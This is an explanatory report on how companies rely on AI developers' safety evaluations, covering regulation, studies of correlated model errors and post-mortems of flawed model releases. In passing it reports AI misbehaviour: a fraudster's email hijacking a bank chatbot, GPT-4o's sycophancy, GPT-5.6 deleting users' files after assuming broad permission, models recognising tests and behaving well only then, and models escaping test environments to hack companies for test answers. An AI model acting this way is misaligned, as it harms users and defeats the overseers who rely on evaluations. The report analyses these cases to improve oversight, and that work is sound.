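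Some companies may not know that they are deployers, because the AI is inside software or a service they buy for another reason. *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, 2026) reports a survey in which only 38% of organisations tracked how their suppliers and other third parties use or govern AI, though more than half used AI themselves when vetting third parties. Tracking a supplier's AI also takes much less than testing it. The published figures from these surveys don't show how many companies ran their own safety tests before adopting a model.

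### Who has to test what

The law requires developers to inform deployers, but many deployers have no legal duty to test the models they use. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand what they can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any large-scale risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

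Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code includes a standard form for the documentation. Developers who sign it commit to answering downstream companies' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. The full safety report goes to the EU's AI Office, and deployers may get only a summary.

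The Act places the main duty to test an application on companies that build "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a developer's model would have to test the system for that purpose. If the bank buys a finished system instead, it must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system and monitor how it works, but it needn't repeat the builder's tests. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The rules wouldn't normally cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

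California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also mainly requires disclosure. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, which gives deployers some reason to trust what they read. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a chatbot that gives thousands of customers bad mortgage advice is unlikely to qualify.

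The standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic have made customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their use. Anthropic's usage policy also sets requirements for high-risk uses. A review of six large developers, summarised in Center for American Progress' *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*, found that none had adopted the think tank's recommendations, which included better safety tools and documentation for deployers. However, the review judged developers against the think tank's own recommendations, and it predates the European duties to provide documentation.

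With responsibility divided like this, a test can go undone without anyone breaking a rule.

| Possible problem | Why the developer may not test for it | Why the deployer may not test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves badly under the deployer's system prompt | It doesn't have the prompt | The model scored well in the system card |
| A customer's email hijacks the model | The danger depends on the tools the deployer connects | The developer reported good results against such attacks |
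| Payroll software gains an AI feature that makes mistakes | It sold the model to the software company | It assumes the software company tested the feature |
| An update to the safeguards changes the answers | It tested the update in its own app | It tested its product before the update |

The foreign regulators who accepted the FAA's certificate for the 737 MAX were in a similar position.

### When each part passes its test

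The developer may test the model, the bank may test its customer database, and a software firm may test the filter that screens the answers. These separate tests would still not cover the interactions between parts that Neumann and Singh warn about.

Their main example is a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that she is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A second AI service classifies all this as a mental-health crisis, so the system passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The company ends up with a formal report on an employee who may only have had a bad afternoon. The database retrieved the right messages, the language model followed the plan, and even the classifier's answer might have been reasonable for someone actually in crisis.

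A bank's chatbot could fail in the same way. The model follows written instructions reliably, which is usually an advantage. The email system correctly retrieves a customer's messages, but one is from a fraudster and contains an instruction to send account details to another address. Testing the email system alone would reveal nothing wrong, and testing the model alone would reveal the problem only if the testers included hostile emails.

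Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If a product has five parts with three possible settings each, trying each setting once takes 15 tests, but trying every combination takes 243 (3⁵). Neumann and Singh add that some systems choose their parts while they run. An AI agent may find and use a tool that nobody considered during testing. Access to the model's weights doesn't solve this, because another company may run filters or databases that the deployer can't inspect.

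Testing the finished product would catch some of these failures but might not show which part caused them. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how data moves between the parts as well as test the model. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often a combination fails whose parts each passed their own tests.

Combinations can also make a product safer. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 3% of harmful requests, and a separate filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, users get a harmful answer to only 0.3% of those requests. But if the filter uses a similar model and misses all the harmful answers that the first model gives, the figure stays at 3%. Separate tests of the model and the filter would give the same results in both cases.

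### Would testing have changed the decision?

The surveys and system cards don't show how many deployers would have chosen differently if they had run their own tests. Relying on a developer's evaluation does little harm if the evaluation is right and the deployer's use is close to what the developer tested.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 companies adopt a model that is unsuitable for ten of them. Each could run a test that catches 60% of unsuitable uses but wrongly rejects 5% of suitable ones. Testing would stop about six bad deployments and four or five good ones. If the model were unsuitable for only two companies, testing would stop about one bad deployment and five good ones. Testing could still be worthwhile if the harm from a bad deployment were much greater than the benefit of a good one. So a survey finding that no companies test wouldn't be enough to show that they all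 should.

A company might also keep the model but use it more cautiously after a test, for example by having staff approve its answers about debt. Counting only the companies that rejected a model would miss this.

Deployers that tested a model and rejected it could supply some of the missing evidence, but they have little reason to publish it. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 included feedback from customers who had early access and ran their own tests. This shows that some customers do test, but a developer chooses which comments to print and is unlikely to include one from a customer that rejected the model.

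## Measurements of shared errors among AI models

A bank that can't repeat a developer's tests can still buy a second model and compare the two models' answers, or have the second model judge the first one's answers before customers see them. As with the filter on harmful answers in the earlier example, this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how often models fail together, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions.

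### Counting shared mistakes

A simple way to measure shared errors is to take the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. Counting how often they agree across all questions isn't enough, because good models agree whenever both are right. If each question has three wrong options, two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time.

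Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors among AI models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using results from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests.

| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair of models | 60% | 42% |

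Chance matches are rarer on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models matched more often than chance. The most striking pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A deployer that bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from their names.

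In a third test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models have in common, because if the human rates a résumé too harshly, every model will look too generous on it.

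Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that starts from the agreement expected of two unrelated models with the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, for a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, they exceed that total by 9.7 points out of a possible 34.7, so their similarity is 0.28. Zero means they agree no more than they would if their errors were unrelated, and one means they always agree. The full version of this measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so that two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as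 disagreeing completely.

### Better models err more alike

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Being from the same company added 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added 5 points, being from the same company added 6.6, and sharing an architecture (the model's basic design) added 7.6.

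Goel and colleagues examined 130 models on two sets of questions and compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models were still more similar to each other. Today's models are far more capable than the ones tested, so if the trend has continued, a deployer that picks the two best gets less independence than these figures suggest.

Overlapping training data is one likely cause of shared errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically why training more models may not help. Suppose one customer in 1,000 has an unusual kind of income, and a bank trains ten models on the same 1,000 customer records. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the records include no such customer, in which case all ten models will lack information about that kind of income. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to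 0.7%. Retraining on the same data helps only with errors caused by randomness in training.

Shared mistakes also limit how much deployers can gain by having several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered questions about Colombian law, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Fifteen models with unrelated errors, each right 75% of the time, would reach 98% by majority vote.

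At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is little evidence that the group had knowledge the vote failed to use. Fifteen random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

### A second model as judge

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Suppose a judge passes any answer that matches the one it would give. The judge would get 80 of 100 questions right, and the model gets 60 right. They are both right on 55 questions and both wrong on 15.

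| | Same wrong answer 33% of the time | Same wrong answer 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the judge passes | 55 | 55 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 5 | 9 |
| Model's score according to the judge | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong answers that the judge catches, out of 40 | 35 | 31 |

At the average rate on Helm, the judge lets through nearly twice as many wrong answers as it would by chance. But it still catches 31 of the 40, so the bank is better off using it, provided the bank can accept that the judge also rejects five right answers.

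Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind on the leaderboard data. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). More generally, all nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy. This doesn't prove that similarity causes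 the higher scores, since researchers don't yet know how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

Judge bias can also affect safety evaluations. If a developer uses a similar model to grade the one it is testing, some of the mistakes the two share will appear in the system card as passes.

### Does another provider help?

Average scores on exam questions may not reveal the weaknesses that attackers look for. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how many different attacks it takes to defeat a given share of a group of models. If one attack works on nearly all of them, the group has little diversity, however many companies made the models. Groups of models trained on the outputs of a common "teacher" model took fewer attacks to defeat than the models they were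 built from. A deployer choosing a backup model should therefore check what it was trained on as well as who sells it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied AI agents that trade in a simulated financial market. They first gave seven models 64 scenarios and recorded how each would trade. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the rest correlated between models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of such models would at best halve the variance of a single model. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main source of correlated failure.

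That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Seven models make only 21 pairs, at most four of which could have shared a provider, so the experiment could easily have missed a provider effect. Kim and colleagues found one using tens of thousands of pairs. The correlated behaviour wasn't necessarily wrong, because the scenarios also varied in recent price movements and analysts' views, and sensible traders might react to those in the same way.

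In the market simulation, the price initially stayed closer to the true value when there were more AI traders. Then the researchers gave every agent the same eight comments in each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When AI agents made up the whole market, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of traders who bought and sold at random. Each simulated market used only one AI model, so the researchers didn't test whether a mixture would have done better, though agents using different models would still have read the same false comments.

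### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the apparent similarity between models could arise because some questions are hard, just as two students who have never met may fail the same hard exam questions.

Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated within each group. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so if accuracy is the only thing considered, they should be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). They actually agree in this way on 82% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, an average of 66%. They therefore look more alike than chance would explain, with a similarity of 0.19 by the earlier formula. When the baseline accounts for difficulty, the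 expected agreement is also 66%, and the similarity is zero.

Using data from the same two leaderboards, Jo and colleagues estimated how difficult each answer option was, so a tempting wrong answer also counted as a source of difficulty. The correlations between models shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had considered difficulty and judged that it didn't explain much of their trend. The newer result is a serious challenge to that judgement. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both the newer study and the one by Kim and colleagues.

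Nobody knows how hard a question is for an AI model, so Jo and colleagues had to infer it from how many models got it wrong. This can hide the shared errors they were looking for. For example, if a law changed last month and every model learned the old version, they will all get a question about the change wrong. The method will classify that question as hard, although a clerk who had read the new law would find it easy.

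In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no correlation beyond what question difficulty explained. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to appear correlated, because some questions that had seemed hard for every model turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They recommend that researchers justify their baseline and check whether the result holds under others.

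It is unclear whether the similarity among the Helm models is real or only reflects how hard the questions were. Some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models seems real, because they formed two clusters that roughly matched who had built them and how, rather than the subjects they were good at.

A deployer can measure how often two models make the same errors without settling why they do. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 13% of the test, compared with 9% if their errors were spread evenly. The second model therefore misses 43% of the first one's errors instead of 30%. The cause matters when the deployer chooses a remedy. If the models learned from the same flawed data, a model trained on different data may help. If the questions are hard, it probably won't, and the deployer may do better to pass hard cases to a specialist.

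### The case for monoculture

Even if models are alike, that might not be so bad. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine three objections to many decision-makers using one algorithm, mainly in hiring. (Manish Raghavan is also an author of the paper on baselines.)

The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that every firm using it will reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a different AI model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had chosen independently. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the important outcome is who gets a job. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A shared algorithm may leave out different people than separate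 algorithms would, but Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect it to be more biased against a particular group.

The second objection concerns people's control over their own prospects. A single algorithm gives applicants only one target to game, but several algorithms favour those who can send out more applications. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that some of these considerations favour using one algorithm and others favour using several.

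Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the third objection, that monoculture wastes information. Several independent algorithms can together identify good candidates better than a single algorithm of equal quality, and they are less likely to give up on a good option after a run of bad luck. Their simulations confirmed both points. But a single algorithm that averaged all the others' estimates was slightly better at picking candidates, because every decision then used all the information. They acknowledge that this may be impractical, since somebody first has to produce the separate estimates. Averaging also helps less when the estimates share errors.

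Accuracy can matter more than diversity. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm had one job to fill. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. A deployer that chose a much weaker model just to be different could easily end up worse off. A single shared algorithm also makes some faults easier to find and correct.

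These are good reasons not to treat monoculture as harmful in itself, but the reply about jobs doesn't apply to most AI deployers. When one firm hires a candidate, the next firm has to consider somebody else, so even firms that share a ranking end up hiring different people. But a bank that adopts a model doesn't prevent a hospital from adopting the same one. Hedden and Raghavan say that their argument about exploring alternatives is strongest where any number of people can choose the same option, and they leave medicine to future work.

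### Do the errors pass to people?

A person who reviews a model's answers is a different kind of check only if the model hasn't already shaped that person's opinion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for such an influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events.

Spiro asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation. Spiro concludes that the three are close to a single forecaster, and contrasts the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people.

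But a correlation of zero is a poor baseline here as well. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If half the events happen, two forecasters who each pick a random number between 40% and 60% for every question will both be far too low on every event that happens and far too high on every one that doesn't. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99, although they share no information or method. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

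To see whether the bias had spread, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but both could have been moving towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for that, the crowd moved only 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points between its earlier forecast and theirs. The uncertainty runs from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them, so the result is compatible with no influence.

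This is weak evidence that people resist AI errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The later forecasts were the first recorded after 1 February 2023, only two months after the launch. Spiro also compared them with models that nobody could have consulted at the time. The Metaculus crowd was much more accurate than any of the three models, so its members had little reason to defer to them. An official who knows less about a subject than the model does may behave differently.

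Spiro also compared the categories of question on which people and models were overoptimistic. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, which suggests that the models learned some of their biases from human writing. This evidence is weak because there were only five categories. If the explanation is right, a human reviewer may share some of a model's errors without ever having used the model.

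### One report, many models

On exam questions, a second model is a partial check on the first, but buying it from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be largely independent. None of these studies measured whether deployers make the same mistake because they trust the same safety evaluation, which can happen even if their models' errors are unrelated.

The false market commentary, which misled AI agents from different model families, is the closest these experiments come to shared trust. An evaluation can also mislead readers without anyone lying. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Every deployer that relied on the evaluation would then be falsely reassured, including one that had bought a second model from another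 company whose tests had the same weakness.

To measure whether a system card leads deployers to make the same error, researchers would need data on what deployers believe. They could ask 50 banks to estimate how often a model will fail in their own product, before and after reading the system card, and then compare both estimates with the actual failures. Suppose the true rate is 3%, the banks' first estimates range from 0.5% to 6%, and after reading the card nearly all of them say 1%. The card would have replaced the banks' varied errors with a shared one, which comparing the models' answers would not reveal.

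## AI flaws that developers' tests missed and many users received

A developer that releases a flawed update can send the flaw to all its users within a day. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several such cases. These accounts are the best sources available because outsiders can't see the companies' internal tests or traffic, but both companies had reasons to present themselves well.

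### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT app. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had tested the update's maths, coding and conversation on standard question sets, and its experts had talked to it. OpenAI had also run safety tests and given the update to a small number of users to see whether they preferred it. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no launch test specifically tracked sycophancy.

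The model did well on the question sets and in the user trial. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it. People tend to enjoy flattery, so those users were a poor check on it. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials used the same kind of rating. Behaviour that the training had encouraged could therefore also score well in the trial, much as an AI judge passes mistakes it shares with the model it judges.

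The ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of ChatGPT's model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the new version. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

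OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce the change prominently. It later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. A company whose staff used ChatGPT had no particular reason to test it again that week.

### Faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic's 2025 case began in the systems that run its models, so a system card could be right about a model and still wrong about the answers that customers received. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September:

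- Some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- A configuration error made some models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related bug, unaware that it also hid the compiler fault. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the bug's cause.

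Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements missed the decline in the quality of Claude's responses. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports. Customers' exposure depended heavily on where they used Claude.

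| Where customers used Claude | Extent of the misrouting |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | About 30% of users had at least one misrouted message |
| Amazon's cloud service | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| Google's cloud service | Less than 0.0004% of requests |

A flaw that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 independent requests has a 33% chance that at least one goes to the wrong server (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). Actual requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

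The other two faults didn't affect the outside cloud services. A company that bought Claude through Google was therefore barely affected, even if it had relied on the same system card as a company that bought directly from Anthropic.

Users noticed the faults first. By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Their reports conflicted because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and took another two weeks to apply the fix everywhere. On 9 September, Anthropic declared two faults resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later, it added that the second had also affected another model, Opus 3.

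### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the office assistant Cowork, and the Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies can use to build AI agents. The changes didn't affect companies that connected directly to the models. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers the changes reached.

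| Change | Result | Days until Anthropic reversed or fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | Users found Claude less intelligent | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity | A bug cleared it again on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | Claude's coding got worse | 4 |

The first change was more a misjudgement than a missed flaw. Anthropic's tests had shown that it slightly lowered intelligence and greatly shortened delays, and Anthropic wrongly expected users to prefer that trade-off.

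The second bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

The third change was an instruction. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks before release and found no decline. When the company investigated the complaints with a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction immediately.

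Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the code that had caused the second problem. Given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. A better automated reviewer might therefore have helped. But Anthropic already knew which code to examine, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would have raised.

### A danger that OpenAI had described

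In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, users reported that it had deleted their files, according to it-daily's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Accidentally Deletes User Files*. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which the model cleared the tables of a database and another in which the technology investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac.

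On 16 July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model would try to change the setting for the location of a user's home folder so that it could work in a temporary folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this mostly happened when users had given the model full access to their computer without the usual protections.

OpenAI had already found the broader tendency. Its system card warned that the model could be too persistent and assume it was allowed to do anything not explicitly prohibited, according to eWeek. A deployer that read this and kept the protections on would probably have avoided these losses, so the case is better evidence that people ignore evaluations than that they trust bad ones.

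The number of users who lost data is uncertain. OpenAI reported "a handful" of cases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident database with an AI-generated summary, describes significant losses among users globally. Both accounts could be true if a few people in different countries had significant losses. The Decoder reported that OpenAI revised its instructions for developers, steered users towards safer settings and began adding safeguards.

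### Would deployers have caught these flaws?

Business customers can notice faults that a developer misses. In February 2026, some of OpenAI's customers reported that entries were missing from their audit logs, which record activity in their accounts. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had moved part of its system to a new service that failed to record them, while a second, unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring. It deployed a fix 2 hours and 17 minutes after opening an incident. This wasn't a flaw in a model, however, and a missing record is much easier to recognise than a slightly worse answer.

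Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on 300 questions a day, the chatbot normally answers 5% of them poorly, and misrouting spoils one in ten of the answers it affects. The bank would usually count about 15 poor answers a day, give or take four. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, as in early August 2025, misrouting would add an average of 0.24 poor answers. Even at the worst hour's rate of 16%, it would add only 4.8, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

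Flattery would have been easier to find, because the update changed the model's general behaviour. A company running a wellbeing service might have noticed it within a dozen conversations with an upset user. But the company would have had to think to test for it, and even OpenAI's experts had only a vague sense that something was wrong.

Skilled outsiders can find some weaknesses before anyone is hurt. The UK's AI Security Institute found its jailbreak of Fable 5 by running its own attacks on the safeguards. But in their accounts of the GPT-4o, Claude and GPT-5.6 cases, the companies mention no customer whose routine test caught the flaw before it reached users.

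The accounts also don't show that customers had relied on a safety evaluation. Customers received the same flattering model whether or not they had read its system card. These cases are strong evidence that one flaw in a shared model or service can reach many people. They are much weaker evidence of correlated reliance, because showing that requires knowing what deployers believed and whether they would have acted differently without the evaluation.

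### One correction for everyone

Central control also lets a developer fix a flaw for everyone. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users in about a day, without waiting for thousands of companies to find the problem and install a fix.

Suppose 100 deployers use the same model, and the developer takes five days to find and fix a flaw. Together, the deployers are exposed to it for 500 days. If each deployer ran a separate model, perhaps only five would have a comparable flaw. But if those five each took 100 days to find and fix it, the total would also be 500 days. Sharing a model would mean fewer days of exposure if the developer fixed the flaw in less than five days.

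A flaw is easier to find when it affects many users. If one affected user in 10,000 posts a convincing example each day, a flaw that affects 500 users produces one post every 20 days on average, while one that affects five million produces 500 a day. Even that many posts may not be enough, because in Anthropic's two cases engineers struggled to distinguish real faults from the usual complaints.

Fixing a model also can't undo some of the damage it has caused. OpenAI could change GPT-5.6, but that wouldn't restore files the model had permanently deleted. Returning to the older version of GPT-4o likewise couldn't undo an impulsive decision that the flattering version had encouraged.

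Developers also can't correct flaws they haven't noticed. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) discusses two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that, some months before, its models had hacked three other companies from a test environment that a contractor had put online by mistake. Anthropic's case shows that serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed for months, although both incidents happened during testing and weren't flaws that customers received.

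Freedman and Hadfield, who are campaigning for independent verification, stress that the public knows about such incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Some flaws may remain secret, and developers seldom publicly report those they catch before release. Like the reports on the London spiral and the 737 MAX, these cases therefore can't show how often testing fails.

### When a model recognises the test

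User complaints helped reveal the flaws in GPT-4o and Claude. Bengio and colleagues warned about models that behave well when they recognise a test. This behaviour could hide a more serious flaw, even if the developer runs the right tests and reports the results honestly.

In a simple case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise:

recorded failure rate = true failure rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

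If a model's true failure rate is 4%, but it recognises 75% of the test questions as tests and never fails those, the developer records a rate of 1%. Adding more questions doesn't correct this error. With 30,000 questions, the margin of error is only about 0.1 percentage points, but the recorded rate is still three points too low.

Test recognition can also distort comparisons between models. A second model that fails 2% of the time and never recognises a test would score 2%, so it would look twice as dangerous as the first when it is really half as dangerous. A developer could report an improvement between two versions that fail equally often in real use if the newer one recognises tests more often.

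Developers could correct their results if they knew what share of the tests a model recognised, but a rough estimate isn't much use. If a flaw never appears in tests the model recognises, a recorded rate of 1% implies a true rate of 2% when the model recognises half the tests, and 10% when it recognises nine-tenths. Tests can also overstate a flaw, because a model that treats a dangerous request as an exercise may comply with it, although it would refuse the same request from a real user.

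A deployer may be able to make its tests look more like normal use than the developer can, for instance by replaying real customer conversations with personal details removed. But if the deployer writes questions in the style of the developer's tests, the model may recognise that those are tests too. The deployer would then get the same misleading result and mistake it for independent confirmation.

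## Arrangements that keep judgement independent

Suppose a developer's safety evaluation has missed a flaw in a model that 50 companies deploy, and that a competent test has a 10% chance of finding it. If all 50 companies run the same test, their combined chance of finding the flaw is still 10%. Five independent tests would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵), and 50 would have a 99.5% chance.

If the 50 deployers test independently but keep quiet, though, on average five find the flaw and the other 45 carry on as before.

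Extra tests also bring diminishing returns. The first 22 raise the chance of finding the flaw to 90%, and the other 28 add only about nine points. But false alarms keep accumulating. If each test has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, 50 tests have a 64% chance of raising at least one, which somebody has to investigate.

The deployers' tests can share some questions. Suppose each deployer can ask at most 100 questions, and 50 of them are the same for everyone. If every batch of 50 questions is equally good and independent of the others, the group still finds the flaw 93% of the time. That is six points lower than with entirely different tests, but the shared questions let the deployers compare results. If 49 deployers get 1% bad answers on those questions and one gets 5%, that company's own instructions or filters are probably at fault.

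Several arrangements could encourage independent checks. They differ in whether they create new information, whether that information reaches others, who pays, and what evidence there is that they work.

| Arrangement | New information | Who learns of it | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's own test | How the model behaves in its product | The deployer | The deployer |
| Third-party assessment | Most when the assessor chooses the methods | The developer, and others if the contract allows | The developer or charities |
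| Government testing | Dangers that need official expertise or secrets | The government and the developer, with some published | Taxpayers |
| Developer's financial stake | How much the developer will bet on its claims | Anyone who sees the terms | The developer |
| Insurance | Claims, and any tests the insurer buys | The insurer, and clients through their premiums | Deployers |
| Incident reports | Failures in real use | Whoever receives the reports | The company that reports |

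### Testing before reading the system card

A deployer that has just read that a model fails 1% of the time may write easier questions, or stop testing once its own result is close to 1%. It can avoid this by committing itself first:

1. The bank lists the failures that would matter to its customers and decides what rate it will accept, say 2%.
2. It runs its test and records the result.
3. It reads the system card.
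4. If it changes its conclusion, it writes down why.

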